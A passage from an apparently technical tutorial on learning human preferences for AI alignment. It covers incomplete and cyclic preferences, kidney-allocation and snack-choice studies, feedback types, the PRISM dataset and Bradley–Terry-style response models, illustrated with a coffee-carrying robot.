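An owner whose θ is exactly 0.5 is indifferent between routes A and B, since both are worth −3.5 to her. If A were 10 cm shorter, she would prefer it. Another owner regards every θ from 0.3 to 0.9 as a reasonable rate for trading metres against seconds. A is better below 0.5 and B is better above it, so she can't rank them. Shortening A by 10 cm moves the crossover to 0.55, which is inside her range, so she still can't rank them. A would have to be more than 80 cm shorter to be better than B at every value she accepts. She can still reject route C, which is worse than both A and B throughout her range.

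More answers can reduce the robot's uncertainty about θ, but they won't narrow her range, because the range is part of what she wants.

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, work out what happens when someone like her has to choose anyway. They assume that she has two utilities and settles each forced choice by weighting them, with a weight that varies a little from one occasion to the next. If x beats y by Δ₁ on one utility and by Δ₂ on the other, the chance that she picks x is roughly

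Φ( (tΔ₁ + (1 − t)Δ₂) / (τ|Δ₁ − Δ₂|) ),

where *t* is the average weight, τ measures how much the weight varies, and Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which rises from 0 to 1. The denominator plays the part that the size of a person's errors plays in an ordinary response model. Here it grows as the two utilities disagree more, so a person who makes no mistakes looks error-prone on exactly the questions that involve a trade-off.

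If the coffee owner drew a new θ uniformly from her range for each forced choice, she would pick A a third of the time. A robot that assumes a single true θ would treat those answers as errors and, by the off-switch argument, would have less reason to defer to her. Benavoli and colleagues prove that a robot with only a point estimate of her utility would never defer to her. They conclude that current alignment practice, in which people must pick one of two replies, is "flawed from the start". Their proof assumes a particular account of how people settle hard choices and a robot that ignores its own uncertainty. The point about apparent errors is more general, since other accounts of choice they cite also lead to it.

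### When people may flip a coin

McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Indecision Modeling*, asked people which of two patients should get the only available kidney, given each patient's age, alcohol consumption and number of young dependents. In their first study, 60 people had to choose a patient in all 15 questions. Another 62 could also answer "flip a coin", and did so 30% of the time (275 of 930 answers).

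When one group had to choose between two patients and another could also flip a coin, the more popular patient received 83% of the forced choices. In the group with the coin option, that patient received 89% after dropping the coin flips and 77% after counting each flip as half a vote for each patient. Neither method recovered the forced-choice result, which suggests that people didn't flip a coin only when the patients seemed equal. If the two groups were otherwise alike, about 71% of the answers that became coin flips would have gone to the more popular patient under forced choice. So people who chose the coin often had a leaning that they didn't want to act on, and a forced choice records that leaning as a preference.

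Letting people decline to choose can change what a system learns from their answers. When people were asked which of two patients should get a kidney, and the only difference was that one had three drinks a week and the other four, those who had to choose overwhelmingly picked the lighter drinker. But most of those who could flip a coin did so. A system trained on the forced choices would learn that one drink a week should decide who gets the kidney.

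People may flip a coin for reasons other than incomparability. In a second study, McElfresh and colleagues asked 132 people to make 40 choices each between two patients, with the option of flipping a coin. They set aside the 26 people who never flipped and fitted several models to each of the other 106. Judging by the best-fitting model, 29 people seemed to flip when the patients were too similar and 22 when both were attractive candidates. Another 8 seemed to flip when both were unattractive and 11, oddly, when one was much better than the other. A neural network or a simpler baseline did best for the remaining 36. The rule closest to incomparability, flipping unless one patient was better on every feature, was the best fit for no one. However, that rule is only one way to model conflict between features, and each fit used only 20 answers. People may also flip a coin to avoid responsibility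 for a life-and-death decision.

The drinks example also shows that someone who ignores small differences will still have no preference after a small improvement, even if she can compare the options. The small-improvement test therefore needs an improvement large enough that she clearly prefers the new A to the old one.

### Preferences that run in a circle

The coffee owner can also have cyclic preferences while following a sensible rule. Suppose she chooses the shorter route when exposure differs by 2 s or less, and the safer route when it differs by more. She then picks A over B, B over C, and C over A. In *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a survey of preference-learning methods, Raheja and Pochhi (2026) explain that cycles arise because different attributes decide different comparisons.

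No θ fits her answers, because choosing A over B requires a θ below 0.5 and choosing C over A requires one above 1. A robot that uses the Bradley–Terry model with the three possible values of θ from the first section will nevertheless favor θ = 1, giving it a probability of 65% after these three answers and about 97% after she has given the same three answers five times. The robot is then almost certain that she prefers B to A, although she has chosen A over B every time.

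It is less clear how often real people have cyclic preferences. In 1969, the psychologist Amos Tversky reported cycles in a small group of people he had selected because they showed the tendency, and researchers have since debated how much of such evidence is due to chance. Pooling data from different people makes the question harder to answer, because a group can have cyclic preferences even when none of its members do.

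### Seventeen snacks

Si (2026), in *Is Complexity the Problem?*, reanalyses an experiment in which 31 people chose once between every pair of 17 snacks, making 4,216 choices in all. A common shortcut is to treat such data as the choices of one "representative" chooser, so that if 84% of people pick KitKat over M&M's, this chooser does so with probability 0.84. In standard models, that probability depends only on the gap in utility between the two options. If the chooser tends to pick X over Y and Y over Z, the utility gap between X and Z is at least as large as either of the other gaps. The chooser should therefore pick X over Z at least as often as X over Y, and at least as often as Y over Z. Economists call this property strong stochastic transitivity.

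The representative snack chooser breaks the rule in 41.8% of the 680 possible triples of snacks and in 99% of all sets of five. For example, KitKat beat M&M's 84% of the time and M&M's beat Fruit Snacks 58% of the time, so KitKat should have beaten Fruit Snacks at least 84% of the time, but it did so only 61% of the time. In 4% of triples, the majority choices form a cycle: 58% chose M&M's over Fruit Snacks, 58% chose Fruit Snacks over Reese's, and 58% chose Reese's over M&M's.

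One explanation is that some pairs are harder to compare than others, perhaps a chocolate bar and a fruit sweet. Si shows that differences in taste are enough. The KitKat figures fit a group in which everyone has a fixed ranking:

| Share of people | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 58% | KitKat, M&M's, Fruit Snacks |
| 23% | Fruit Snacks, KitKat, M&M's |
| 16% | Fruit Snacks, M&M's, KitKat |
| 3% | KitKat, Fruit Snacks, M&M's |

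The Reese's cycle has a similar explanation. Suppose a third of people rank the snacks, from best to worst, M&M's > Fruit Snacks > Reese's, a third rank them Fruit Snacks > Reese's > M&M's, and a third rank them Reese's > M&M's > Fruit Snacks. Then two-thirds prefer M&M's to Fruit Snacks, two-thirds prefer Fruit Snacks to Reese's, and two-thirds prefer Reese's to M&M's. Including people with other rankings can bring these majorities down to 58%.

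Differences in taste between people can explain only some patterns of group preference. If 90% of people prefer X to Y and 90% prefer Y to Z, at most 10% disagree with each step, so at least 80% must prefer X to Z. If only 60% did, some people must have been inconsistent or found that pair especially hard. For KitKat and Fruit Snacks, the same calculation gives a minimum of 42%, well below the actual 61%. All 680 triples pass this test, and every set of four or five snacks passes the corresponding test.

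The explanation could easily have failed, because it allows only 4.8% of all conceivable patterns for five snacks. The most permissive model with a single chooser and hard-to-compare pairs allows 11.7%, yet it fails on 26% of the real sets of five. A separate task also gave direct evidence that tastes differed. The same people compared each snack with a 3 Musketeers bar ten times. Nine always preferred Fruit Snacks to the bar and the bar to M&M's, while six always had the opposite order.

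So a violation in pooled data is poor evidence that anyone is irrational, or that people need a more complicated utility function. It doesn't show that everyone is consistent either. To find a cycle in one person's preferences, a researcher has to give that person all three comparisons, ideally more than once, and record who answered. Si's other dataset contains 192,000 judgements of which image looks more like an original. About 30% of its triples break strong stochastic transitivity. Differences between people could account for all but 0.1% of triples, but nobody can check this against individual answers because the dataset doesn't publicly identify who gave them.

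### The other options on the list

The usual extension of the Bradley–Terry model to longer lists implies that adding an option never changes the odds between the options already there. In the kidney study, adding the option to flip a coin raised the odds in favour of the more popular patient from 5:1 to almost 8:1. The people who would have picked the less popular patient may have been the most willing to flip a coin, so, as with the snacks, the shift need not mean that any individual's ranking changed.

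Other context effects can occur within one person. Marketing researchers have studied the decoy effect since the 1980s, with mixed success in reproducing it. A decoy route of 2.5 m with 3.5 s of exposure is worse than A on both counts, so no sensible owner would take it, but adding it to the list can make A look better. An owner who chooses B when the list is A and B may then choose A when the list also contains the decoy. The robot would infer a θ above 0.5 from one answer and below 0.5 from the other, and a model that allows for errors would settle near 0.5, although the two answers reflect the list more than how much she cares about the laptop.

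The order of the options also affects which one people choose. *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment* (Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues, 2025) includes the tendency to pick the first or last item among the biases that do not shrink as a dataset grows. If route A always appears first, the estimate of its appeal will include the effect of its position. Randomising the order easily fixes this problem. To detect decoy effects, a designer has to repeat some pairs with different options around them, which takes extra questions.

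### Letting people decline to choose

The simplest remedy is to add an answer such as "I can't say". This stops the system from recording preferences that people don't have, but each use gives less information about which option is better. The kidney study showed that the answer's meaning is also unclear. Wang doubts that separate buttons for "equal" and "incomparable" would help, because most people don't know the distinction and a panel of trained experts would not represent the public. Asking again with one option slightly improved avoids having to explain the distinction, but it at least doubles the number of questions for each doubtful pair.

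It is also easier to collect these answers than to learn from them. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) found that language models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, rarely chose the coin flip in similar questions. The models still seldom chose that option when it was replaced with wordings such as "both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information". Using such models in place of people in a survey about hard choices would therefore be misleading.

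The researchers then fine-tuned four smaller models on 3,960 answers from the second kidney study. The best model's accuracy on new answers rose from 45% to 66%. The models had never chosen the coin before this training. Afterwards they chose it often, but they predicted poorly when people would choose it. More than 60% of their coin flips came where the person had picked a patient, and they missed more than 75% of the flips people made. Some of these errors were unavoidable, since each model had to predict the answers of 132 different people from descriptions of the patients alone.

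### Several utilities at once

Another remedy is to keep several utilities and call one option better than another only when all of them rank it higher. The result is a partial order, which ranks some pairs and leaves others unranked. For the coffee owner with a range of θ, A and B both rank above C, but neither A nor B ranks above the other.

Wang sketches a system that would do this with several reward models, each using a different acceptable set of weights. If every model scores the same option higher, the system prefers that option, and if every model scores two options equally, it is indifferent. If the models rank the options differently, the choice is hard, and a small improvement to one option usually won't settle it. For the coffee robot, two models are enough, one with θ = 0.3 and one with θ = 0.9, because utility is linear in θ and a route that scores higher at both ends of the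 range also scores higher in between. Wang offers this as a concept and has not tested it.

Benavoli and colleagues show that once a person can report incomparability, deferring to a rational person is again never worse than acting alone. Because several utilities are harder to estimate than one, they expect the robot to remain more uncertain and defer more often. Someone also has to decide how wide the range should be. If the owner's range ran from 0.3 to 3, she could not rank any two of the three routes, and the robot could not recommend one. Wang concedes that a driverless car can't hand every hard choice to its passenger, so a system that must act quickly will sometimes have to pick arbitrarily.

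### Dropping the single score

A *general preference model* takes two replies and predicts how likely people are to prefer the first, without scoring either reply on its own. It can therefore represent cycles, in which people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Deciding how to use the model is difficult because there may be no best reply. *Nash learning from human feedback*, which Raheja and Pochhi credit to Rémi Munos and co-authors, uses an idea from game theory to look for a policy whose replies people would prefer to those of any other policy at least half the time.

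A 58% majority prefers Reese's to M&M's, M&M's to Fruit Snacks, and Fruit Snacks to Reese's. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these preferences gives all three snacks the same score and wrongly predicts an even split for every pair. A system trained on those scores could end up always serving M&M's, although 58% of people would rather have Reese's. The Nash policy serves each snack a third of the time, and no other policy beats it in more than half of comparisons.

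This flexibility requires more data. A utility model of seventeen snacks has to learn only 16 utility differences, but there are 136 pairs, and a model that makes no assumption about how pairs relate has to learn each one. A network can share information across similar pairs, but it has no table of scores for a designer to inspect. The policy may also have to randomise, which makes little sense for someone who has a firm favourite. If the cycle comes from differences between people, as it can with the snacks, learning each person's ranking would serve them better than finding the best policy for their combined preferences.

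### Imposing transitivity

Designers can also keep the single ranking and defend it as a standard that preferences should meet. The traditional argument is that cyclic preferences make a person easy to exploit. If the coffee owner would pay a cent to swap B for A, another to swap C for B, and another to swap A for C, a salesman can repeat these trades until she runs out of money. Once she sees this, she might prefer the robot to act on a corrected version of her preferences.

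Rodemann and colleagues make a broader case for this approach, which they call prescriptive alignment. They argue that people are fairly good at stating rational axioms but rather bad at following them. Observed choices also come from unrepresentative samples, and survey biases distort them, so a system that copies these choices copies their faults. The researchers would rather start from explicit axioms, which anyone can examine, and use observed behaviour to correct a system after deployment.

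The weakness of this approach is that the axioms can't supply the missing preferences. Transitivity implies that one of the owner's three answers must change, but not which one. Fitting a Bradley–Terry model resolves the inconsistency without her input, whereas an interviewer could show her the cycle and ask which answer she wants to revise.

Transitivity is easier to defend than completeness. A person who sees that her preferences form a cycle may well agree that something is wrong, but one who can't compare A and B has made no obvious mistake. Benavoli and colleagues point out that a person with two utility functions still chooses consistently whenever both rank the options the same way. They object to forcing completeness on people, while Rodemann and colleagues object to copying behaviour uncritically. A designer could accept both objections by requiring transitivity where a person has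 preferences and leaving other pairs unranked.

### Norms instead of preferences

Tan Zhi-Xuan and co-authors go further and propose that preferences are the wrong target. According to Wang, they think an AI system should follow norms specific to its role, much as people expect a doctor or teacher to meet the standards of the job. For a robot that carries coffee around an office, these norms might include delivering promptly and not endangering colleagues' equipment.

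In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) further criticize preference rankings because they record what someone chose but not why. A ranking cannot distinguish a person who puts work first out of ambition from one who does so under social pressure. Knowing the reasons would also help a system apply someone's values to a new situation. They propose "thick" models instead, which represent values and norms together with their justifications. An assistant using one might ask whether a user who mentions health wants a longer life or more vitality and joy. They also observe that nobody can ask about every possible pair of options, so whoever writes the questions already needs some theory of what matters to people. To find out whether someone values integrity, for example, an interviewer has to know to ask about telling the truth when it would be unkind. They describe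 their approach as still mostly theoretical, with few working examples.

Wang replies that norms produce hard choices too. When a short route passes the laptop, prompt delivery conflicts with protecting equipment, and the robot's role may not determine how to weigh one against the other. Wang adds that behavioural data are plentiful, while the alternatives tend to rely on experts and so are less democratic.

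The reply refutes the idea that norms would remove incomparability, but norms could still be useful. A norm against carrying an open mug over a laptop lets the robot rule out some routes without using any weights. Norms can also cover cases in which other norms conflict. For example, one could say that the robot must ask the owner which route to take if she is free, and otherwise take the route that her colleagues expect.

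## Choosing what people are asked to give

The coffee robot's owner can tell it about the laptop in many ways. She can pick one of two routes, rate a route out of ten, carry the mug herself while the robot watches, push the robot aside as it nears the desk, hit the off switch, or say "mind the laptop". Some of these narrow θ more than others, some take more effort, and each can mislead the robot differently.

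| Feedback | What it reveals | What it costs the person | Usual bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise choice | Which of two alternatives is better, but not by how much | Looking at both, which is quick for short clips and slow for long texts | Produces an answer even where there is no preference |
| Ranking | The order of a whole list | Effort that grows quickly with the list | Guesswork in the middle of the list |
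| Rating | Roughly how good one alternative is | One look and a number | People use the scale differently and crowd its upper end |
| Demonstration | One good way to do the whole task | Time and skill | Reflects what the person is able to do |
| Correction | What is wrong with the current plan, and a better direction | Attention at the right moment | Small faults go uncorrected |
| Stopping the system | That carrying on looks worse than halting | One press, but constant watching | Rare, and sometimes a false alarm |
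| Click | Which of the displayed items attracted her | Nothing extra | Depends on what the system displayed, and confuses curiosity with liking |
| Free text | Features and reasons nobody thought to ask about | Minutes of writing | Leaves out what the writer takes for granted |

The costs are rough, because studies usually count answers and not the minutes people spend on them.

Ranking several replies produces many comparisons at once, but they contain less information than the same number of independent comparisons. *Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment* (Shi, 2026) describes how annotators for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, ranked between four and nine replies to each prompt. A ranking of nine replies yields 36 pairs, but there are only 362,880 possible rankings, which 19 yes-or-no answers could tell apart. An annotator who carelessly puts the worst reply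 first also gets eight pairs wrong at once. OpenAI's engineers found that such closely related pairs encouraged overfitting, in which a model learns the quirks of its sample, so they trained on all the pairs from one prompt as a single unit.

### Every kind of feedback as a choice

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, propose one way to interpret all these kinds of feedback. They treat each as a choice from a set of options by someone who tends to choose what is better for her. The designer has to specify two things. The *choice set* contains everything the person could have done instead, whether or not anyone showed her a list. The *grounding function* maps each option to the robot behaviour it stands for, because a reward function scores behaviour and can't score a push or a sentence. If *c* is her choice, ψ(*c*) the behaviour it stands for and *r* the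 reward, the chance that she makes that choice is

P(*c*) = exp(β·*r*(ψ(*c*))) / Σ exp(β·*r*(ψ(*c*′))),

where the sum runs over every option *c*′ in the choice set. The number β measures how reliably she picks the best option. At β = 0 she picks at random. When β is very large she almost never errs, so her choice rules out every reward function that scores another option higher.

When the owner compares routes A and B, the choice set is just those two routes, and each stands for itself. The formula then reduces to the Bradley–Terry model, and a reliable owner who picks B has a θ of 1 or 3, as before.

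A correction takes more interpretation because the robot has to infer a whole route from a momentary nudge. Suppose the robot sets off along route A and the owner nudges it away from the desk. Under the rule that Jeon and colleagues describe, the robot infers the path closest to its original plan that keeps the same start and end and passes through the point she pushed it to. Closeness is measured so that the rest of the path bends smoothly. Suppose this rule turns A into B after a nudge and into C after a hard shove, and keeps A if she leaves the robot alone. Her nudge then implies that B beats A, so θ is above 0.5, and that B beats C, so θ is below 2, which leaves only θ = 1. The correction settles what the comparison left open because she had three options instead of two.

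But nobody showed her those three options, and the robot may have the set wrong. If it is too heavy for her to push as far as route C, an owner with θ = 3 will also just nudge it to B, and the robot will wrongly infer that θ = 1. Doing nothing also counts as a choice. An owner with θ = 1 gains only 1 unit by nudging the robot from A to B, so she may not bother if she is on the phone, and the robot will then infer that θ = 0.25. A more cautious designer can treat the nudge as a comparison between only the old route and the new one. Both 1 and 3 then remain possible values of θ, but the inference doesn't depend on whether she could have pushed harder.

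The same recipe applies to the off switch, which otherwise gives a robot little to learn from. Pressing it counts as choosing whatever the robot has done so far, followed by standing still. Suppose a delivered coffee is worth 7, as in the off-switch example, and the owner stops the robot after 1 m of route A, before it reaches the laptop. She has chosen an outcome worth −1 over one worth 5 − 3θ, so θ must be above 2. If she leaves the switch alone, the robot learns only that θ is below 2.

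Jeon and colleagues model praise and punishment as a choice between what the robot did and what the person expected it to do. An owner with θ = 3 would then give route B a thumbs-up if she expected A and a thumbs-down if she expected C. A system that treats thumbs as an absolute score would wrongly interpret the thumbs-up as satisfaction with B, when she only preferred B to the route she expected.

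The robot treats an instruction as standing for all the routes that satisfy it and averages over them. Suppose "be quick" covers routes A and B, while "stay clear of the laptop" covers only C. An owner with θ = 1 wants B, which neither phrase singles out, but she does better with "be quick" because its routes average −4.5, compared with −5 for C. A tidy hallway can also count as feedback. A robot that finds shoes in a row by the door can infer that somebody wanted them there, because someone must have lined them up.

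Every kind of feedback becomes evidence about the same reward function, so a robot can in principle combine the different kinds. It can also learn from which kind a person chose to give. An owner who switched the robot off when they could have nudged it probably thought a nudge wasn't enough. The designer still has to supply the choice set, the grounding and β, and the same β probably won't suit both a panicked button press and a considered comparison.

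### Six kinds of feedback in simulation

Comparisons are the usual choice in reinforcement learning from human feedback, partly because researchers assume that people find them easier to give than absolute scores. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues tested how well five other kinds of feedback could replace comparisons in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025). Their ten simulated environments included walking, swimming, robot-arm and driving tasks. In each environment, they trained one reward network per kind of feedback and then trained a new agent to score well on that network.

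The six kinds of feedback were ratings from 1 to 10, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions and comparisons of descriptions. A description is a score for roughly how much a cluster of similar situations and actions is worth. Each dataset had either 10,000 clips of 50 steps or 10,000 clusters. The network learned from a demonstration by treating it as preferred to random behaviour, which worked better than comparing it with other mediocre attempts.

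Comparisons had no general advantage. Both kinds of description usually produced the best agents, although demonstrations produced the best ones in the swimming task. In three environments, some kinds of feedback led to agents as good as the experts. In others, including the swimmer and a four-legged "ant", the agents did much worse than agents trained on the true reward. When Metz and colleagues added errors, reward networks that had learned from descriptions lost little accuracy, while those that had learned from ratings and comparisons lost more. Averaging the six reward networks worked as well as the best single kind of feedback for one running body, but no better than the average kind for a walking one.

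All of this feedback came from software that could read the true reward, which limits how far the ranking applies to people. The simulated describer scored each cluster by its true average reward, which no person could do reliably. It also scored single moments, whereas a rating covered a 50-step clip and the network had to infer which steps deserved credit. That difference alone may explain part of the advantage. The simulated comparisons left out near-ties, which people find hardest to judge. 10,000 demonstrations would also take a person far longer than 10,000 ratings. The experiments are good evidence that designers can learn from feedback other than comparisons, but they don't establish which kind makes the best use of a person's time.

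Agents trained to control the ant performed poorly even though their learned rewards correlated closely with the true reward, while agents controlling a simulated humanoid came close to expert performance with learned rewards that correlated weakly. A high correlation on recorded clips is therefore weak evidence that a reward model will train a good agent.

### What people say and what they reward

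Asking people directly what matters to them is cheaper than any of these methods, but it works only if their answers match how they later rate responses. PRISM, a public dataset that Kirk and co-authors collected in late 2023, contains stated preferences and ratings from the same people. Participants first used sliders from 0 to 100 to rate how important it was that an AI model be factual, helpful, safe, creative and so on. They then held about six conversations each. Up to four models answered each opening message, and participants rated every answer from 1 to 100. After each conversation, they reported why they had chosen the best answer and wrote comments in their own words.

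In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) reanalysed the data, with 1,396 participants and 29,347 rated answers from 21 models. They compared only answers that the same person received to the same message, so a harsh rater or a difficult topic could not distort the results.

Length had the strongest link to the ratings, though no slider mentioned it. An answer one standard deviation longer than its rivals got 5.6 more points on average, after allowing for the model that wrote it, its place on the screen and its other measured features. Lists and headings were associated with 1.9 more points, and refusals or disclaimers with 2.1 fewer. The sliders distinguished poorly between attributes, with average importance at 90 for helpfulness, 89 for factuality and 87 for fluency. Chen and colleagues therefore looked at each person's relative priorities, meaning how far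 they rated an attribute above or below their own average.

Whether these priorities matched the ratings depended on how the researchers measured the attributes. They first measured them from the text of each answer, for example by counting numbers and capitalised words for "factual and informative". People who gave an attribute a higher priority did not give its text measure detectably more weight in their ratings. The researchers then measured each attribute by the model's reputation for it, meaning how other participants had perceived the model that wrote the answer. Priorities did match ratings on this measure. In an analysis with both measures, each standard deviation increase in priority added an average of 0.85 points to the weight on reputation and 0.00 to the weight on the text measure. The link disappeared when the researchers paired each priority with models' reputation for a different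 attribute.

People may know they want informative answers without knowing that length and headings make an answer seem informative. Participants did find longer answers more factual. Another explanation is that the text measures were bad, since the count of numbers and capitals had almost no relation to how factual people found an answer. Reputations also average over many raters, which removes much of the noise. Chen and colleagues can't separate these explanations with PRISM, so a gap between sliders and ratings is weak evidence that people misunderstand themselves. The gap is still a good reason not to use a slider marked "informative" to set the length of an answer.

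Participants' comments were more useful than their slider ratings for estimating how much weight each person gave to length. Automatic rules found requests for shorter answers from 7% of participants and for longer ones from 24%. People who asked for shorter answers in their other conversations gave length less weight. On the fitted line, someone who did so every time would give length 6.2 points less weight than someone who never mentioned it, enough to cancel the average preference for longer answers. When the estimate used only earlier conversations, the difference was 3.5 points. Adding people's relative priorities from the sliders did not detectably improve the estimate. The exact sizes are uncertain because the rules caught only about a fifth of the requests that a human coder noticed, and the researchers added this analysis after writing their plan.

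Predicting someone's next choice was much harder. A pooled model, which ignores who is rating, put 65.8% of answer pairs in the right order. Adding the sliders did not improve this, and adding demographic information made it worse. The most useful personal information, such as a participant's comments in other conversations, added 0.13 percentage points, or about one more correct pair in 770. Replacing the pooled model with a more flexible one that still used no information about the individual added 1.11 points, or one more correct pair in 90.

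However, the weight on length seemed to vary between people by about three-quarters of its average size. Six conversations were far too few to estimate any one person's weight precisely, and estimates from two halves of the same person's conversations had almost no correlation. In simulations with differences of the same size, the correlation was nearly as low. Personal information might therefore help more with a longer history. But when Kirk and co-authors returned to 530 of the participants two years later, they again found only marginal gains from training on an individual's own preferences.

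PRISM's models are now old, and the dataset capped the length of their answers, which had a median of 57 words. When every answer is short, a longer one often contains more information. People may well feel differently about an extra paragraph from a current assistant, so the 5.6 points for length may not reflect a fixed human preference.

### Reviews and clicks

Recommender systems provide another test of how useful people's own words are, because these systems have traditionally relied on behaviour. *Collaborative filtering* predicts that a person will like what people with similar histories liked. A common version, matrix factorisation, represents each person and each item as a short list of numbers, fitted to a table of who rated or clicked on what. It needs no description of anyone's tastes, but it has little data about new users, a problem known as cold start.

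Ryu and Yanaka (2025), in *Enhancing Rating Prediction with Off-the-Shelf LLMs Using In-Context User Reviews*, gave language models a person's past reviews and asked them to predict that person's other ratings. The models did about as well as matrix factorisation. Reviews of particular items helped more than general descriptions of taste, which fits the PRISM result that concrete requests were more informative about length than abstract priorities were. Asking the models to write a hypothetical review before predicting the rating also helped.

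In *Text as the Richest Preference Signal*, Cruz, Kleinberg and Abebe (2026) compared predictions from written profiles with predictions from a table of interactions. The text-based predictions were much better for people with short histories and remained competitive as the histories grew. Most of the useful information survived when a language model condensed each profile into a small table of features, which a designer can inspect. The best predictions combined all three sources. An earlier study, *Large Language Models are Competitive Near Cold-start Recommenders* (2023), found that language models given only a description of someone's tastes could compete with collaborative filtering when there was little history.

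It would be premature to stop recording clicks and rely on reviews instead. da Silva, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do Reviews Really Contribute?*, consider it an open question how much reviews add to a strong collaborative method. Reviews also take more effort, since someone has to try the item and then write about it, while a click is a by-product of using the service. And reviews can leave out preferences. *Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations Using Natural Language User Profiles* (2024) describes profiles that a language model wrote from people's reviews. The average rating was 4 out of 5, so the vast majority of profiles contained only positive preferences, and anything people seldom mentioned was missing. A diner with a nut allergy, for example, could review many restaurants without mentioning it.

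Text has one advantage over a list of numbers, which is that the person can correct it. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) points out that alternatives usually differ in several ways at once, so a choice rarely shows which difference mattered. The paper proposes putting what a model has inferred from people's choices into ordinary language, which people can then edit. After the coffee owner picks route B over route A, the robot could write, "You want me to keep away from the laptop." She might reply that she doesn't care about the laptop, but that route A blocks the printer.

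Written descriptions can also be converted into numbers that people would struggle to give directly. In *AI Agents Can Enable Superior Market Designs*, Rusak, Manning and Horton (2025) asked people to describe their preferences about the roles they might be assigned. A language model converted the descriptions into utilities, which the researchers used as inputs to methods for allocating the roles. Some of these methods are rarely used because people find it laborious to provide the numbers themselves.

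### How the interface changes answers

People can answer the same question differently depending on how it is presented. In *Same Words, Different Judgments*, Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026) asked people to judge the same content as text and as speech. Averaging about nine raters made both sets of judgements reliable, with a score of about 0.80, where 1 is perfect. (By the standard formula, a single rater would score only about 0.31.) Yet agreement between the text and audio judgements was close to chance. Listeners were less biased towards longer replies than readers were, and paid more attention to the user's needs.

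People who rate written replies may therefore prefer longer ones partly because they can skim them, whereas a listener has to hear the whole reply. A company that trained a voice assistant on text ratings would risk making it more long-winded than its users want.

Other layout details matter less. PRISM shuffled the order of its sliders for each participant, and Chen and colleagues found that an item's position changed its average importance by at most 1.4 points out of 100.

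Some designers change the interface to make hard judgements easier. Shi describes DxHF, an interface in which a language model breaks two long replies into separate claims, fades the less relevant ones and draws lines between claims that correspond. The person still chooses one reply. The display should make a factual contradiction easier to spot, but it could also draw attention away from tone or clarity, which don't belong to any single claim. The language model also influences what the person notices, so its errors can affect the feedback without being noticed.

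Another interface arranges many clips of robot behaviour by similarity and lets a person compare whole groups. It then converts each choice between two groups into preferences between pairs of individual clips. This produces more data per answer, but some of those preferences may be wrong. A robot's owner can prefer a group of mostly short routes while disliking one reckless route in it, and the conversion may record that route as better than a safe one from the other group. Shi gives no figures for how much either design improves the feedback, so it makes sense for designers to check a sample of the answers against ordinary comparisons.

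### Matching the question to the decision

To set θ for the coffee robot, it is better to ask the owner to choose between routes B and C than to rate the laptop's importance from 0 to 100. She prefers C only if θ is above 2, whereas a rating of 90 doesn't show how many metres she would add to spare the laptop a second. Similarly, a designer deciding how long a chatbot's answers should be can show people a short and a long version of the same answer, or ask which length they want. Chen and colleagues consider such direct questions promising, though the questions still need testing against later choices. Abstract priorities are better suited to choosing between whole assistants, since in PRISM they matched the models' reputations.

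When a designer doesn't yet know what matters, free text is a sensible start. The owner's remark about the printer gives the robot a new feature, which comparisons between the old features would never have revealed. Comparisons can then measure how much the printer matters to her. Corrections are useful when the owner can see a fault more easily than she can describe it, if she is already watching. Clicks are adequate for suggestions she can safely ignore, but they are a poor basis for a decision she would want to think over.

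Before asking users for more information, it is worth checking whether their answers would improve predictions of what they choose. A fair test uses a person's answers to predict her later choices and compares the results with those of a good model that treats all users alike. In PRISM, improving that shared model would have helped users more than any questionnaire, without taking any of their time.

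## Turning answers into an estimate

If the coffee robot's owner never made mistakes, choosing route B over route A would rule out θ = 0.25. But people misread questions and lose concentration, so the robot needs a response model. If that model is wrong, the robot can draw the wrong conclusion from a sensible answer.

### The Bradley–Terry model and its relatives

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the chance that the owner picks B over A is

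P(B over A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(u(B) − u(A)))),

where *u* is her utility and β, as before, is her reliability. At β = 1 she picks the better route 73% of the time when the gap in utility is 1, and 99.3% of the time when it is 5.

The psychologist Louis Thurstone had proposed a similar model in 1927. He assumed that each option makes an impression equal to its utility plus a random error, and that people choose the option with the stronger impression. Thurstone's model uses normally distributed errors, but if the errors follow a slightly skewed distribution called the Gumbel, the result is exactly the Bradley–Terry formula. A Stanford textbook on learning from human preferences also traces the approach to Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry's 1952 work, Duncan Luce's 1959 choice axiom and Daniel McFadden's 1974 work in econometrics.

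The two models nearly agree on close choices. If a designer scales Thurstone's model to match Bradley–Terry at small gaps, both give the owner a 73% chance of picking the better route when the gap is 1. At a gap of 5, Thurstone's model gives a 0.09% chance of picking the worse route, compared with 0.7% under Bradley–Terry. One slip of the finger on an easy question therefore misleads a robot more if it uses Thurstone's model.

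With more than two options, the choice follows the Boltzmann model, which Jeon and colleagues apply to every kind of feedback. Bradley–Terry is the case with two options. Raheja and Pochhi describe the Plackett–Luce model as the extension of Bradley–Terry to rankings. It treats a ranking as a series of choices, in which the person picks the best option from the whole list, then the best of what remains, and so on. With θ = 1 and β = 1, the owner puts B first 58% of the time and then C ahead of A half the time, so the ranking B, C, A has a 29% chance.

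### Updating on an answer

Suppose the robot starts with equal probabilities for the three values of θ, and the owner picks B over A. Using Bayes' rule, the robot multiplies each value's starting probability by the chance that she would pick B if that value were correct, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

| | θ = 0.25 | θ = 1 | θ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility of B minus utility of A | −0.5 | 1 | 5 |
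| Chance of picking B if β = 1 | 0.38 | 0.73 | 0.99 |
| Posterior if β = 1 | 0.18 | 0.35 | 0.47 |
| Posterior if β = 0.2 | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.42 |
| Posterior if β = 5 | 0.04 | 0.48 | 0.48 |

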